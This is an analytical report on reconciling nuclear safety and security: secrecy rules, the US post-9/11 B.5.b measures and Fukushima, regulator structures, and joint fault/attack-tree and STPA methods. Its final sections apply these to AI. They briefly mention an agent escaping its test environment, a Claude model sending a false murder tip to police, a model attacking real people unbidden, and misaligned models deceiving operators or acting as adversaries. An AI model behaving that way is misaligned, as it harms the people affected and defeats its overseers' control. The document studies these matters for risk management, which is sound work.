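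Nuclear security generally restricts the kind of information that safety staff share. Publishing a pump's failure rate does not make it fail more often, but an attacker who learns how quickly the guards respond can plan around them. WENRA's *Interfaces between Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Security* (2019), a report by western Europe's nuclear regulators, gives examples of confidential information: the number of guards, their response times and the attack scenarios a plant has prepared for. INSAG also worries that news of one malicious act may encourage others.

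A safety study is hard to place under either rule, because a saboteur could try to cause the same combinations of failures it identifies. In the example with two pumps and one water tank, a saboteur who read the analysis would learn that destroying the tank is enough. INSAG therefore advises plants to protect detailed results that might "identify a path to produce significant damage".

Incident reports can raise the same problem. The NRC's 1985 report on Davis-Besse described the locks and key-card doors that operators had to get through. Those details helped other plants check whether their own operators could get through in an emergency, but they could also have been useful to an intruder.

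INSAG accepts that a plant may, as an exception, have to withhold a safety finding that reveals a weakness, or release some general security information so that the public is adequately informed. In the IAEA's 2023 report, INSAG and the agency's security advisers, AdSec, wrote that people in nuclear security share too little information, and that security suffers because staff do not understand the threat or the principles for meeting it. In their view, general information about physical protection does not weaken a plant and may deter attackers.

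WENRA's report is an example of how to separate principles from details. Several of its recommendations come from a restricted-circulation German guideline of 1995. WENRA published the principle that plants should add security measures where the safety design alone leaves them vulnerable, but not the rest of the guideline.

### The measures the NRC ordered

In February 2002, after the attacks of 11 September, the NRC ordered US plants to prepare for losing a large area of the site to fire or explosion, such as an airliner crash might cause. The requirement was in section B.5.b of the order, and the industry still calls the measures "B.5.b". The order is not available to the public, according to the US National Academies' *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety and Security* (2016).

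The measures were fairly simple. Asahi Shimbun's *NISA kept U.S. plans for nuke plant failure to itself* (January 2012) reports that the accompanying 2006 guidance required plants to keep portable batteries and containers of compressed air, write procedures for working the vent valves and cooling systems by hand, and train operators to use them. The NRC's task force on the Fukushima accident (2011) also lists extra sources of cooling water, ways to lower the pressure in the reactor, and ways to spray water on spent fuel.

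When a plant loses all its electricity, instruments go blank and many valves stop responding. A fire engine can still pump water into the reactor, but only if the reactor's pressure is low, so operators first have to open valves to release steam. The steam raises the pressure in the containment building, which they may then have to vent. A battery can power a gauge or a valve's controls, compressed air can move some valves, and a trained person can open others by hand.

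The NRC designed the measures for attacks, but a plant could need the same batteries and procedures if a flood cut off its electricity. The agency eventually put the requirement into its public regulations in the 2009 revision, which also introduced section 73.58 on conflicts between safety and security.

### What reached Japan

Officials from Japan's regulator at the time, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), visited the NRC in 2006 and 2008 for briefings on the measures. The Japan Times' *NRC briefed NISA on contingencies; Tepco in dark* (2012) reports an account by Tatsuya Taguchi, who worked in NISA's safety technology department. According to Taguchi, the Americans gave the visitors nothing in writing, did not let them take notes, and barred them from discussing the briefings with outsiders, including the companies that ran Japan's nuclear plants.

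Former NISA officials gave the Asahi Shimbun another explanation. They said the agency had looked at ways to apply the measures in Japan but had not told power companies or other government bodies because it saw no imminent threat of a total power failure.

Both accounts may be true, but they differ on what went wrong. According to Taguchi, secrecy kept useful information from the people who needed it. According to the other account, NISA did not think the information was useful and might have ignored it even if the NRC had published everything.

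Japan's parliament, the National Diet, set up an independent inquiry whose findings support the second explanation. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012) says that NISA had told operators they could leave a total loss of power out of their planning because it was unlikely and plants had other protection. NISA then had the operators write the justification for this. The regulators and Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran Fukushima Daiichi, had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause such a loss.

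Under the American conditions, NISA could also have required portable batteries on safety grounds without mentioning the NRC or terrorism, because it didn't need secret information to see that a plant without electricity needs another source of it.

TEPCO later reached a similar conclusion about itself. TEPCO's *How Did We Come to Know about B.5.b?* (2012), a presentation to the committee monitoring its reforms, has the subtitle "It Passed by Our Unobservant Eyes Many Times". The company acknowledged that the measures were secret but listed public clues it had missed:

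- In 2006 a study for the US Congress recommended water sprays that could cool spent fuel even in a badly damaged building.
- In December 2006 a research institute of the US electricity industry released a report on coping with conditions beyond a plant's design basis.
- In April 2008 a notice about the loss of large areas of a plant appeared in the Federal Register, where the US government publishes its rules.
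- In April 2001, before the attacks, European requirements for new plants already considered using portable equipment in accidents.

Such clues are much easier to see after an accident, but they do show that secrecy hid the American order better than it hid the idea behind it.

### Whether the measures would have prevented the accident

The order, the briefings and NISA's failure to pass on what it heard are well documented, but it is much less certain that the measures would have changed what happened.

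The National Diet of Japan's inquiry concluded that "the accident may have been preventable" if NISA had passed on the American measures and TEPCO had put them in place. The inquiry also found that, given the poor training and preparation, nobody could have changed the course of events once the plant had lost all power. These findings are compatible because the measures would have supplied some of the missing preparation.

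The NRC designed the measures, and its own task force thought they could have helped in an accident like Fukushima but would have had "limited effectiveness", for two reasons. Plants needed only enough equipment for an event at one reactor, whereas the tsunami cut off power to several. Plants also did not have to protect the equipment from floods or earthquakes. They had to store it more than 91 metres from anything a fire or explosion might destroy, which makes sense for an airliner crash, but a tsunami can flood the whole site.

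There was also very little time, at least at one reactor. The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety* (2014) concluded that operators without any electricity have a few hours at most to restore cooling. Even with backup batteries on site, they may not be able to connect them soon enough. The inquiry's timeline, which uses TEPCO's computer estimates of when the reactor cores began to suffer damage, shows how much the three reactors differed:

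| Reactor | Estimated start of core damage | Time since the tsunami's peak |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 11 March, 18:50 | About 3 hours |
| Unit 3 | 13 March, 10:40 | About 43 hours |
| Unit 2 | 14 March, 19:20 | About 76 hours |

At Unit 1, a trained crew with batteries at hand would have had to find out what was wrong and act within about three hours, in the dark and between aftershocks. The case for the measures is stronger at Units 2 and 3, where some cooling continued for much longer. But the explosion at Unit 1 on 12 March disrupted work at the other reactors, so their chances depended partly on what happened at Unit 1.

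Procedures and training might have mattered more than equipment, since a flood cannot destroy them. The National Research Council found that improvised pumping failed to cool the reactors because workers had difficulty lowering the pressure and venting the containment. The American procedures covered both tasks. Workers at Fukushima used torches and a manual with missing sections. A TEPCO official told the Asahi Shimbun that a fully prepared crew would not have had to begin by discussing how to open the vent valves.

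The measures would therefore probably have saved time, and might have prevented or reduced the damage at Units 2 and 3. The evidence does not support a stronger claim, because a plant that had met the American requirement exactly could still have lost both its generators and its portable equipment to the same wave.

After the accident, the US nuclear industry started a programme called FLEX, which places portable pumps, generators and batteries on and off nuclear sites. The industry published its approach, which suggests that the NRC could have given Japanese companies a useful outline of the earlier measures while keeping its studies of aircraft damage secret. Sharing the outline would have carried some risk, because attackers who know that a plant relies on portable pumps can look for them.

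The Fukushima accident also weakened the plant's security, and secrecy has limited what others can learn from it. The National Academies' committee knew of no public account by TEPCO of what the disaster did to the plant's security systems. It inferred from TEPCO's other reports and a visit that cameras, alarms and barriers had probably been badly affected. Early on 15 March, about 650 workers left the site, including the team that controlled access, which did not return until the afternoon. The committee knew of no significant security incident during this time, but recommended giving security systems their own protected power supplies.

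### Two cultures

After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, INSAG introduced the idea of a safety culture, the attitudes and habits that lead people to give safety problems the attention they deserve. The idea of a security culture came later, and the 2005 amendment to the physical protection convention included a duty to develop one. The definitions are very similar, and in both cultures staff should follow procedures, question what they see and report what is wrong.

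According to the IAEA's INSAG-24, security staff often have military or police backgrounds, whereas other plant staff tend to be engineers or people who know how to run and maintain machinery. WENRA found that the two groups differ in focus, approach and language, which it attributed partly to training and experience.

Suppose a technician notices that a fence alarm goes silent whenever a nearby pump starts, and wants to warn every plant that has the same alarm. The security manager wants to keep the fault secret from anyone outside the plant. Each is following the rules of their own profession, and either could see the other as irresponsible. They could agree to post a guard at the fence and have the manufacturer warn its other customers about electrical interference, without naming the plant. To find this solution, both have to understand why other plants need the warning and why this plant's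 name should stay secret.

WENRA recommends combined training and joint assessment teams to develop this kind of understanding. Its task force compared rules and past incidents in both fields and identified thirteen areas where safety and security meet, from computer systems to escape routes. One recommendation, taken from Britain's regulator, is to treat an event as "cause agnostic" until someone has confirmed what started it. Staff would begin cooling the reactor and securing the site at the same time, without first deciding whether the cause was a fault or an attack. WENRA found that national or international rules already covered most of the thirteen areas, but it did not measure how well plants followed them.

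In the IAEA's 2023 report, AdSec and INSAG consider that separate safety and security cultures were "necessary and useful" when strengthening nuclear security became a priority. Security was a new and fairly small field that needed its own identity, or the larger and older field of safety might have absorbed it. The advisers now want the two cultures to move together, although their wording varies. They suggest a joint culture as a possible long-term goal in one place, call for a "strongly coordinated culture" in another, and formally recommend an integrated culture instead of two separate ones.

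Their other recommendations are more concrete:

- Governments should consider safety and security together when they write laws and set up institutions.
- Countries with separate authorities should arrange dedicated cooperation between them.
- The IAEA should replace its different glossaries with a common one, and plan a comprehensive series of standards covering both subjects.
- Safety and security experts should train each other.
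- Specialists should do more work on assessing both kinds of risk together.
- Authorities and operators should release more information that is not sensitive.

The advisers are more doubtful about merging the documents that set out the fundamentals of each field. The safety document contains principles, for example that the operator has prime responsibility for safety. The security document lists the essential elements of a state's security system. These elements are more prescriptive, and the advisers do not think they can be turned into principles. Most safety principles are also relevant to security, so a common set is possible. But states would still need the list of security elements in some form, so merging the documents would not give them a single simple one.

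Safety and security can be integrated only so far, because a state has to make certain acts crimes, gather intelligence and look for stolen material at borders. Those duties must be specified even if safety and security have a stated shared purpose.

### One regulator or two

INSAG-24, the earlier IAEA report, observes that many countries see advantages in a single regulator for safety and security, because one body can more easily keep its rules compatible. Countries with two regulators need a formal way for the regulators to consult each other. According to the IAEA's 2023 report, a growing number of countries have a single regulator, and most countries without nuclear power already do.

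| Country | Arrangement | Recent or notable change |
|---|---|---|
| United States | One regulator, the NRC | The NRC recently eliminated its separate security office |
| United Kingdom | One regulator | Security regulation joined the safety regulator in 2007 |
| Japan | One regulator since 2012 | It replaced NISA after Fukushima |
| France | One body for safety, another for security and control of nuclear material | The division remains |
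| Australia | One body for safety, another for security and control of nuclear material | The division remains |

Even a single regulator has to rely on other organisations for part of security. It usually gets threat information from intelligence agencies, and it cannot replace the police or the army. Choosing between one regulator and two therefore means deciding where to put the boundary between organisations.

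A single regulator can also separate safety and security internally. The NRC set up its Office of Nuclear Security and Incident Response in 2002, when security work was growing rapidly. A separate office gives specialists their own managers and budget, and makes it harder for a department focused on keeping reactors running to neglect security. Without one, it may be easier for the same people to review a new fence and a new escape route together. But the NRC has eliminated the office while also proposing to loosen its security rules, so if performance later changes, it will be hard to tell which decision caused it.

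Japan has also tried to make its nuclear regulator more independent. NISA was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and the parliamentary inquiry concluded that it had lost its independence from the industry. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *The Fukushima Nuclear Accident and Crisis Management* (2012) lists the launch of the Nuclear Regulation Authority in September 2012 among the main changes that followed the accident. The new authority is outside that ministry and took over safety, security and the domestic work that supports IAEA safeguards.

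NISA had regulated both the safety and the physical protection of power plants, yet the American measures did not reach Fukushima. A regulator will not prepare for an event it does not believe can happen, even if its departments communicate well.

The new authority's record is mixed. In September 2020 an employee at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, another TEPCO plant, used a colleague's identity card to enter the control room. The authority's staff learned of this almost at once, but its commissioners did not hear until January 2021 and had meanwhile continued to consider whether TEPCO was fit to run the plant. Information can fail to reach decision-makers even within one organisation. But the authority could use its powers over operations to enforce security. After finding that intruder alarms had also been out of order, it barred TEPCO in April 2021 from moving nuclear fuel at the plant, which prevented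 a restart, and did not lift the ban until December 2023. A separate security regulator might have needed the safety regulator's help to impose such a ban.

None of these reports compares the results of single and divided regulators, and there seems to be no good evidence that either performs better. AdSec and INSAG say only that having the staff in one organisation may make the work easier, and that each country's circumstances determine the choice. A fair comparison would be difficult because serious accidents and attacks are too rare for meaningful statistics, and countries with different regulatory structures also differ in their industries, courts and police.

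Researchers could look at more frequent events instead. They could compare how many plant changes both kinds of specialist review, how long conflicts between safety and security stay unresolved, or how well guards and operators work together in exercises. However, regulators often keep security inspections and exercise results secret, and this also makes it harder to find out which structure handles secrecy best.

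### Openness and secrecy in AI

AI developers face similar decisions about what to publish. A test of a model's hacking ability produces a score, a record of what the model did and perhaps a working method of attack. The score helps outsiders judge the danger and is of little use to a criminal, but the method could help a criminal a great deal. It would therefore be a mistake to share everything from the test as a safety result or withhold it all as a security secret.

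The following arrangement illustrates how the nuclear experience could apply to some typical kinds of information. The right arrangement in a particular case would depend on the model and the threat.

| Information | Main benefit of sharing it | Main danger | Plausible first audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model's score on a hacking test | Outsiders can judge its abilities | Slight | The public |
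| The fact that a filter failed | Other developers can check theirs | Attackers may start looking for the gap | Other developers and the regulator, then the public |
| The exact wording that defeated the filter | Developers can reproduce and fix the failure | Anyone can copy it | Developers with the same weakness |
| A flaw that a model found in someone's software | The owner can repair it | Attackers can use it until then | The software's owner |
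| How an agent escaped its test environment | Others can close the same route | Some help to attackers while the route is open | Anyone running similar tests |

*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, reports that each company, while testing unreleased models, found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government before making the announcement. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said that there was no immediate threat to the public and that newer US standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected. Both companies have brought forward their move to those standards to the first half of 2027.

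The companies kept the weakness secret but made the remedy public, so a bank that has never heard of the new mathematics can still start replacing its old cryptography. The NRC kept both secret, so a plant operator in Japan could not learn from the NRC's measures that it should buy the batteries.

The bank will, however, have trouble deciding what to replace first, because without the names of the algorithms it cannot tell whether its most important system is affected. It also has to take the claim partly on trust, although The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the United States, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. As in 2006, some governments know more than the companies that have to act. Before someone else rediscovers the weakness, those governments will need to tell the companies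 enough to set priorities.

A computer security researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker privately and publishes the details after a repair or an agreed deadline, often 90 days. Nuclear guards, by contrast, may keep a weakness in a building secret for as long as the building stands. Since many AI security staff come from computer security, they may be more willing to publish than their nuclear counterparts. Safety staff at an AI developer may be less open than nuclear safety staff, because a description of how a model failed can reveal how the company trained it. The nuclear pairing of safety with openness and security with secrecy therefore fits AI companies poorly.

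The custom also works only if someone can make the repair. A software company can send out a new version within days, but a developer cannot recall a model whose weights are already public, so a published attack on that model may stay useful indefinitely.

Incident reports are a more routine test of openness. When Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". The delay appears to have had at least two parts. Developers need better monitoring to notice incidents sooner, and a deadline for telling whoever is affected once they have noticed. Confidentiality could not justify either part of the delay here, because telling the police that the tip was false would have revealed nothing dangerous.

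A licence could set separate deadlines for telling the people affected, the regulator and the public, regardless of what disclosure laws already require. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a company's servers through a flaw that the company has not repaired. The developer could have to tell the company within, say, a day and the regulator within three, and publish an account within 90 days that leaves out anything still dangerous. A single deadline would be either too late for the company or too early for the public, since the flaw might still be unrepaired.

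Governments and companies also have to decide what to share with rivals. Jeffrey Ding's *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) studies when states help rivals with technology for keeping nuclear weapons safe and secure. One example is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone without the right code from arming a nuclear weapon. A country has good reason to want its enemy to have these locks, because a weapon stolen from the enemy or launched by accident could hit that country.

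The idea of a lock on a nuclear weapon is easy to share, and American officials spoke about it publicly in the 1960s. More complex systems are harder to share because, as Ding stresses, they depend on practical knowledge that experts pass on by working together. That takes trust, and each side may fear that the other will learn how its weapons work. Similarly, an AI developer can publish the idea of monitoring agents for signs of escape, but helping a rival make the monitoring work might involve showing it parts of a model or its training, which both companies and governments have reasons to avoid.

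### What the AI institutes call themselves

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. In June 2025 the US government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The British institute's work does not support reading these changes as a move from accidents to misuse. Its 2026 investigation of Claude Mythos 5 concerned a model that attacked real people without anyone wanting it to, which is a problem of accident or misalignment. The problem appeared while the institute was testing hacking ability, a security subject, so its staff would have needed to study both accidents and misuse whatever the institute was called.

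Still, calling an institute a security body may make it easier to recruit from intelligence agencies and obtain classified information, but harder to publish what it learns. Neither institute is a licensing authority, so their experience is little help in deciding whether an AI regulator should be one body or two. It does suggest a regulator should define its duties by the harms it has to examine, because governments can change the meaning of "safety" and "security" much faster than they can replace specialist staff.

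The Chinese word *anquan* and the Russian word *bezopasnost* can each mean either safety or security, but nuclear specialists who use these languages still distinguish the two. Chinese texts commonly use *anbao*, which suggests guarding, for nuclear security, and Russian texts add the word for "physical". Specialists presumably make the distinction because people who write rules need to know whether they are discussing rules about pumps or rules about guards.

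Governments need to take the same care when they negotiate over AI. The English version of an agreement on AI *anquan* might promise cooperation on "safety", which an American reader could take to mean preventing accidents and misalignment. A Chinese official might also have cyberattacks or harmful content in mind. Both sides would understand more clearly what they had agreed to if the text listed the hazards.

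## Methods that analyse accidents and attacks together

Varnado and Whitehead's guide to vital areas adapts a fault tree built for accidents to cover sabotage, after which safety and security analysts work separately. Other researchers have tried to keep accidents and attacks in one model throughout. *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021) surveys fourteen such methods, most of which build on fault trees. Analysts using systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) instead start from who controls what, and consider only late in the analysis whether the cause is error or malice.

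### Merging fault trees and attack trees

An attack tree is the security counterpart of a fault tree. The attackers' goal is at the top, and the steps that would achieve it are below, joined by AND and OR gates. In the simplest joint method, an analyst attaches an attack tree to a failure at the bottom of a fault tree to show how someone could cause that failure. An attack–fault tree is more flexible, because component failures and attack steps can appear together anywhere in it. Some versions also have gates for steps that must happen in a particular order.

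The earlier example of a plant with one water tank and two pumps shows what merging adds. The safety tree was:

Harm = tank lost OR (pump A lost AND pump B lost)

The analyst now gives each loss two possible causes. For pump A:

Pump A lost = A fails by chance OR attackers disable A

Doing the same for pump B and the tank, and then working out every minimal combination that causes harm, gives six:

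| Combination | Type |
|---|---|
| The tank fails | Accident |
| Both pumps fail | Accident |
| Attackers destroy the tank | Attack |
| Attackers disable both pumps | Attack |
| Attackers disable A, and B fails | Mixed |
| Attackers disable B, and A fails | Mixed |

The merged tree adds the two mixed combinations, in which one pump fails by accident and attackers disable the other. These are missing from the safety assessment, which doesn't include attackers, and from Varnado and Whitehead's target sets, which treat a protected pump as certain to work. The merged tree includes pump A's failure rate of 1 in 100 even when attackers can reach only pump B.

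Merging also exposes a difference in arithmetic. Suppose a pump has two independent faults, with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2, and either would stop it. The chance that at least one occurs is:

0.1 + 0.2 − (0.1 × 0.2) = 0.28

Now suppose these are the chances of success for two ways of sabotaging the pump. Attack trees usually assume that the attacker picks the better one, so the attack's chance of success is 0.2. As Kolb and colleagues point out, an OR gate therefore means different things in the two kinds of tree. Anyone who merges the trees has to decide for each gate whether the causes are accidents that can all happen or options from which an attacker chooses.

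### Attack steps without a probability

A merged tree can produce a single figure for risk only if every attack step has a probability. If nobody can justify a probability for a step, an analyst may be tempted to guess. In the example, both pumps fail together about once in 1,700 demands and the tank fails once in 100,000. An attack on the tank comes last on the list of priorities if the analyst guesses its chance is one in a million, but first if the guess is one in a thousand. The ranking then depends almost entirely on the guess, even though it looks calculated.

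A safer approach is to assume that the attack happens and calculate the chance of harm that follows. With the tank and pump A protected, that chance is 0.01 for an attack on pump B. If *f* is the number of such attacks per year, and the regulator's limit for core damage is once in 100,000 years, these attacks alone would exceed the limit when:

0.01*f* > 0.00001, so *f* > 0.001, or one attack in 1,000 years

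This leaves the unknown frequency visible, and the people who set the design basis threat can judge whether one attack in 1,000 years is plausible.

*Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2024) assigns probabilities to chance failures and costs to attack steps, then calculates the attacker's highest probability of success for each budget. In a small example, the attacker succeeds by disabling either of two components. Disabling one requires both an attack, which costs 10 units, and a fault in that component, which has a probability of 0.5.

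| Attacker's plan | Highest possible cost | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Attack one component without knowing about faults | 10 | 0.5 |
| Attack both without knowing about faults | 20 | 0.75 |
| Check for faults first, then attack a faulty component | 10 | 0.75 |

Knowing about the faults helps this attacker as much as doubling the budget would. The informed attacker spends only 7.5 units on average, because a quarter of the time neither component is faulty and attacking is pointless. An insider at a nuclear plant who knows which equipment is out for repair has this advantage, so the operator has a reason to restrict the repair list to people who need it. Separate safety and security analyses could easily miss this advantage, since safety staff usually hold the failure rates and security staff think about what attackers know.

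The cost of mounting an attack is easier to estimate than the frequency of attacks, but it means little for an attacker backed by a state, and no one can add it to an accident frequency to get a total risk.

### Adding time

Ludovic Piètre-Cambacédès and Marc Bouissou, of the French electricity company EDF, added time to the trees. Their paper *Beyond attack trees* (2010) applied Boolean logic driven Markov processes (BDMP), a method engineers had first used for safety, to attacks. *Modeling safety and security interdependencies with BDMP* (2010) modelled safety and security together.

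BDMP keeps the gates of an ordinary tree but replaces each item at the bottom with a Markov process, a small model that moves between states at set rates. A pump might move from "working" to "failed" and back after repair, and an attack step from "idle" to "active" to "succeeded". Triggers link parts of the tree so that, for example, attackers start on an inner door only once they are through the fence. Software can then calculate the average time to success and the chance of success within a given time, and list attack sequences in order of probability.

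An earlier example had doors and walls that delayed intruders for nine minutes and guards who arrived in six, so the defence held. Suppose instead that nine minutes is an average, and that the time varies as BDMP's standard attack step assumes. The chance that the intruders finish before the guards arrive is:

1 − e^(−6/9) ≈ 0.49

A defence that always works in one model therefore fails almost half the time in the other. The real failure rate is probably somewhere in between. A fixed delay doesn't account for luck and skill, but the standard formula includes some implausibly fast break-ins because it gives intruders the same chance of getting through in the first minute as in any later one. Analysts can use a more realistic process if they have data from tests on real doors, but they still have no figure for how often anyone will try to break in.

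*Safety and Security Interactions Modeling Using the BDMP Formalism* applies the method to a pipeline and its control system. It ranks the ways a safety problem could arise, by accident or malice. It also uses a simpler case to show how to decide what to do when a safety requirement conflicts with a security one.

Such conflicts are harder to express in a tree than they sound. A locked door is dangerous in a fire and an unlocked one is dangerous in a burglary, so the model has to represent the same door in opposite states:

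Harm = (fire AND door locked) OR (burglar AND door NOT locked)

Basic fault trees and attack trees have no NOT gate. Some joint methods add one, and others, including BDMP, give the door two states. But Kolb and colleagues concluded that researchers still poorly understood how safety and security interact. The methods they surveyed mostly combined existing tools, without adding elements to represent the interactions or measures to weigh safety against security. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg later provided one such measure, which sets an attacker's costs against the chance that the system fails.

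### Starting from control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed STPA for systems in which harm can occur even though every part works as designed. William Young and Leveson extended it to security under the name STPA-Sec. In both versions, analysts look for commands that would be unsafe in some circumstances, and they do this in four stages:

1. They list the losses that nobody would accept, such as deaths or a radioactive release, and the conditions that could lead to them.
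2. They draw the control structure, which shows the people, teams and machines that give commands, what they command, and what information comes back to them.
3. They take each command and ask how it could be unsafe.
4. They ask what could cause each unsafe command, including mistakes, faults and hostile acts.

Suppose that a guard can unlock the door of a plant's pump room from a distance. An operator who needs to get in phones the guard, who checks a camera and sends the command. The loss to avoid is a radioactive release. STPA gives four ways in which a command can be unsafe:

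| Unsafe command | Consequence | Cause by error | Cause by malice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guard does not unlock the door when the operator needs a valve | The core may overheat | The guard does not hear the phone | Attackers have cut the phone line |
| The guard unlocks the door for an intruder | The intruder can disable the pumps | The guard mistakes the intruder for the operator | The intruder is wearing a stolen uniform |
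| The guard unlocks the door too late | The core may overheat | Another alarm is keeping the guard busy | Attackers set off that alarm on purpose |
| The door stays unlocked for too long | Someone can follow the operator in | The guard forgets to lock it | An insider persuades the guard to leave it open |

The analyst completes the first two columns before thinking about causes. The conflict between safety and security is plain by then, because the first two rows concern the same command and call for opposite behaviour. The last two columns also show where one remedy would address both faults and attacks. For example, a second phone line helps whether the first is faulty or an attacker has cut it.

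None of this requires a probability, which is a strength for analysing attacks. But the results depend on what the analysts know. An analyst who had never thought of a false alarm as a distraction would leave that cell empty, and no calculation would reveal the omission.

### Sandia's invented shipment

*System Theoretic Frameworks for Mitigating Risk Complexity* (2018), by Williams, Osborn and Kalinina of Sandia National Laboratories, appears to be the fullest nuclear trial of joint methods in the open literature. It examines the transport of spent fuel between countries. It covers safety, security and IAEA safeguards together because studies of such transport mostly dealt with safety, included little on security and typically left out safeguards.

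The scenario involves moving spent fuel between three invented countries by rail, barge and lorry. In the first country, the train derails where a length of track is missing, and agents of a foreign state, posing as terrorists, attack it. If they defeat the guards, they take enough spent fuel to obtain plutonium for a weapon, put dummy rods in its place, and set off an explosion so that the theft looks like terrorism. An IAEA inspector later examines what is left.

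The researchers already had a separate computer program for each part of this scenario. One estimated the radioactive release from the derailment, another simulated the fight, and the third estimated whether the theft would succeed or inspectors would detect it. They linked the three with software that builds dynamic event trees, which branch as the simulation runs instead of having fixed branches in a fixed order like ordinary event trees. A severe derailment, for example, increases the release and injures guards, but the wreckage also slows the attackers. Telling the local police about the shipment in advance brings help sooner but may also leak the route.

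The simulated fights show why the links matter. The figures are the chance that the guards stop the attack:

| | 2 guards | 4 guards | 8 guards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 attackers | 43.4% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 attackers | 47.5% | 96% | 100% |
| 7 attackers | 19.2% | 65% | 93% |

A security study that assumed all eight guards were healthy would give them a 93 per cent chance against seven attackers. If the derailment had injured four of them, the chance would be 65 per cent, and if it had injured six, 19 per cent. The exact figures deserve some caution because, in the simulation, two guards do slightly better against five attackers than against three, presumably due to random variation between runs.

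The team also applied STPA to six commands, two each for safety, security and IAEA safeguards. These included keeping the vehicle within its speed limit, immobilising the rail car, and reporting to the IAEA within 48 hours that the fuel had left the site. But the team left out the last stage of STPA, the search for causes, because it considered analysts' way of doing it too informal and inconsistent. Analysts consider error and malice at that stage, so the study only partly tests what STPA adds to a joint analysis of accidents and attacks.

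Williams and colleagues report several findings that cut across the three fields:

- There might be no single body responsible for the shipment from start to finish.
- Emergency crews and security reinforcements would have to coordinate at the site of a derailment.
- Inspectors who examined the fuel containers would have both safety duties and duties under IAEA safeguards, and these could conflict.
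- Each handover between armed escorts could double as a check on where the fuel was.

These findings are useful, and acting on the last would take almost no effort, but it is less clear that the formal methods produced them. The researchers said that writing a realistic case and thinking through its risks had helped to reveal them. An experienced transport planner might have spotted the missing overall authority without STPA. The paper compares joint and separate assessments in general terms, but it does not count the hazards that the separate ones missed. The shipment was also imaginary, so nobody could check the analysis against real events.

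Sandia researchers have applied the same approach to small reactors, in *Security, Safety, and Safeguards (3S) Risk Analysis for Small Modular Reactors* (Williams, Cohn and Osborn), and to movable ones, in *Security, Safety, and Safeguards (3S) Risk Analysis for Portable Nuclear Reactors* (Williams, Osborn and colleagues). Joint analysis is useful at such plants because they may have few guards and rely more on their design for protection. But here too, most of the evidence comes from hypothetical plants. Joint methods are hard to test because real plants' data are secret or commercially sensitive. *Development of Integrated Nuclear Safety and Security Risk Criteria*, which combines a probabilistic safety assessment with an analysis of attackers' routes, uses a hypothetical Sandia design for this reason.

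### Applying joint methods to AI

Researchers began seriously adapting these methods to frontier AI in 2025. They had to account for a third source of harm, the model itself, and for a system that can't be broken down into separate parts like a nuclear plant's pumps and valves.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, explain why nuclear risk assessment cannot be applied directly to AI. An engineer can combine the known failure rates of a power grid's parts, but nobody has failure rates for the parts of a neural network. A model may also fail in ways its designers never listed. Under the framework, assessors therefore work forwards from the model's capabilities, knowledge and access, and backwards from societal harms. They then put each risk in a broad band for likelihood and another for severity, and record their assumptions.

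Hostile users and misaligned models both belong in this search. Assessors trace how people could misuse a model's strengths or exploit its weaknesses, and they also consider whether it might deceive its operators or pursue goals of its own. The suggested formula for likelihood, however, suits misuse best:

chance of harm = chance that the capability exists × chance that someone misuses it × chance that misuse causes harm

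Suppose that these are 0.5, 0.01 and 0.1. Their product is 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000. If the last two figures could each be ten times too high or too low, the product could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction, so broad bands represent the result better than a precise figure. For a misaligned model, the middle figure would instead be the chance that the model uses the capability against its developer's wishes, for which there are even fewer data than for misuse.

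Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, aim for more precise figures. They break an attack into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each step, and the damage. Experts estimate these with and without the help of AI. Suppose that 50 criminal groups each make four attempts a year, one attempt in ten succeeds, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected damage is:

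50 × 4 × 0.1 × $1 million = $20 million a year

If a model raises the success rate to 15 per cent, the damage rises from $20 million to $30 million, so the model accounts for the extra $10 million. This calculation requires an estimate of how often attacks happen, which nuclear analysts avoid making. Such an estimate is easier to defend for hacking, because criminals attack companies all the time and leave records. Biological attacks are so rare that the records give little more than an upper limit on their frequency.

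The method handles hostile users well because it starts by counting them. Murray and colleagues also intend it for loss of control, but they have tested it mostly on hacking. With a misaligned model, there are no attackers to count. An analyst might count the agents' runs instead, but copies of one model tend to behave alike. If 1,000 copies each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of misbehaving, the expected number that misbehave is one, whether a single copy misbehaves now and then or all of them do so together on rare occasions, though the second case could be far more dangerous.

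*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) treats threat modelling, the usual term for the analysis of attacks, as risk modelling with an adversary who means to cause harm. On that view, a joint analysis can cover accidents and misuse with one set of scenarios, adding an adversary where needed. A misaligned model could also be the adversary, although the definition was written for people such as criminals and terrorists.

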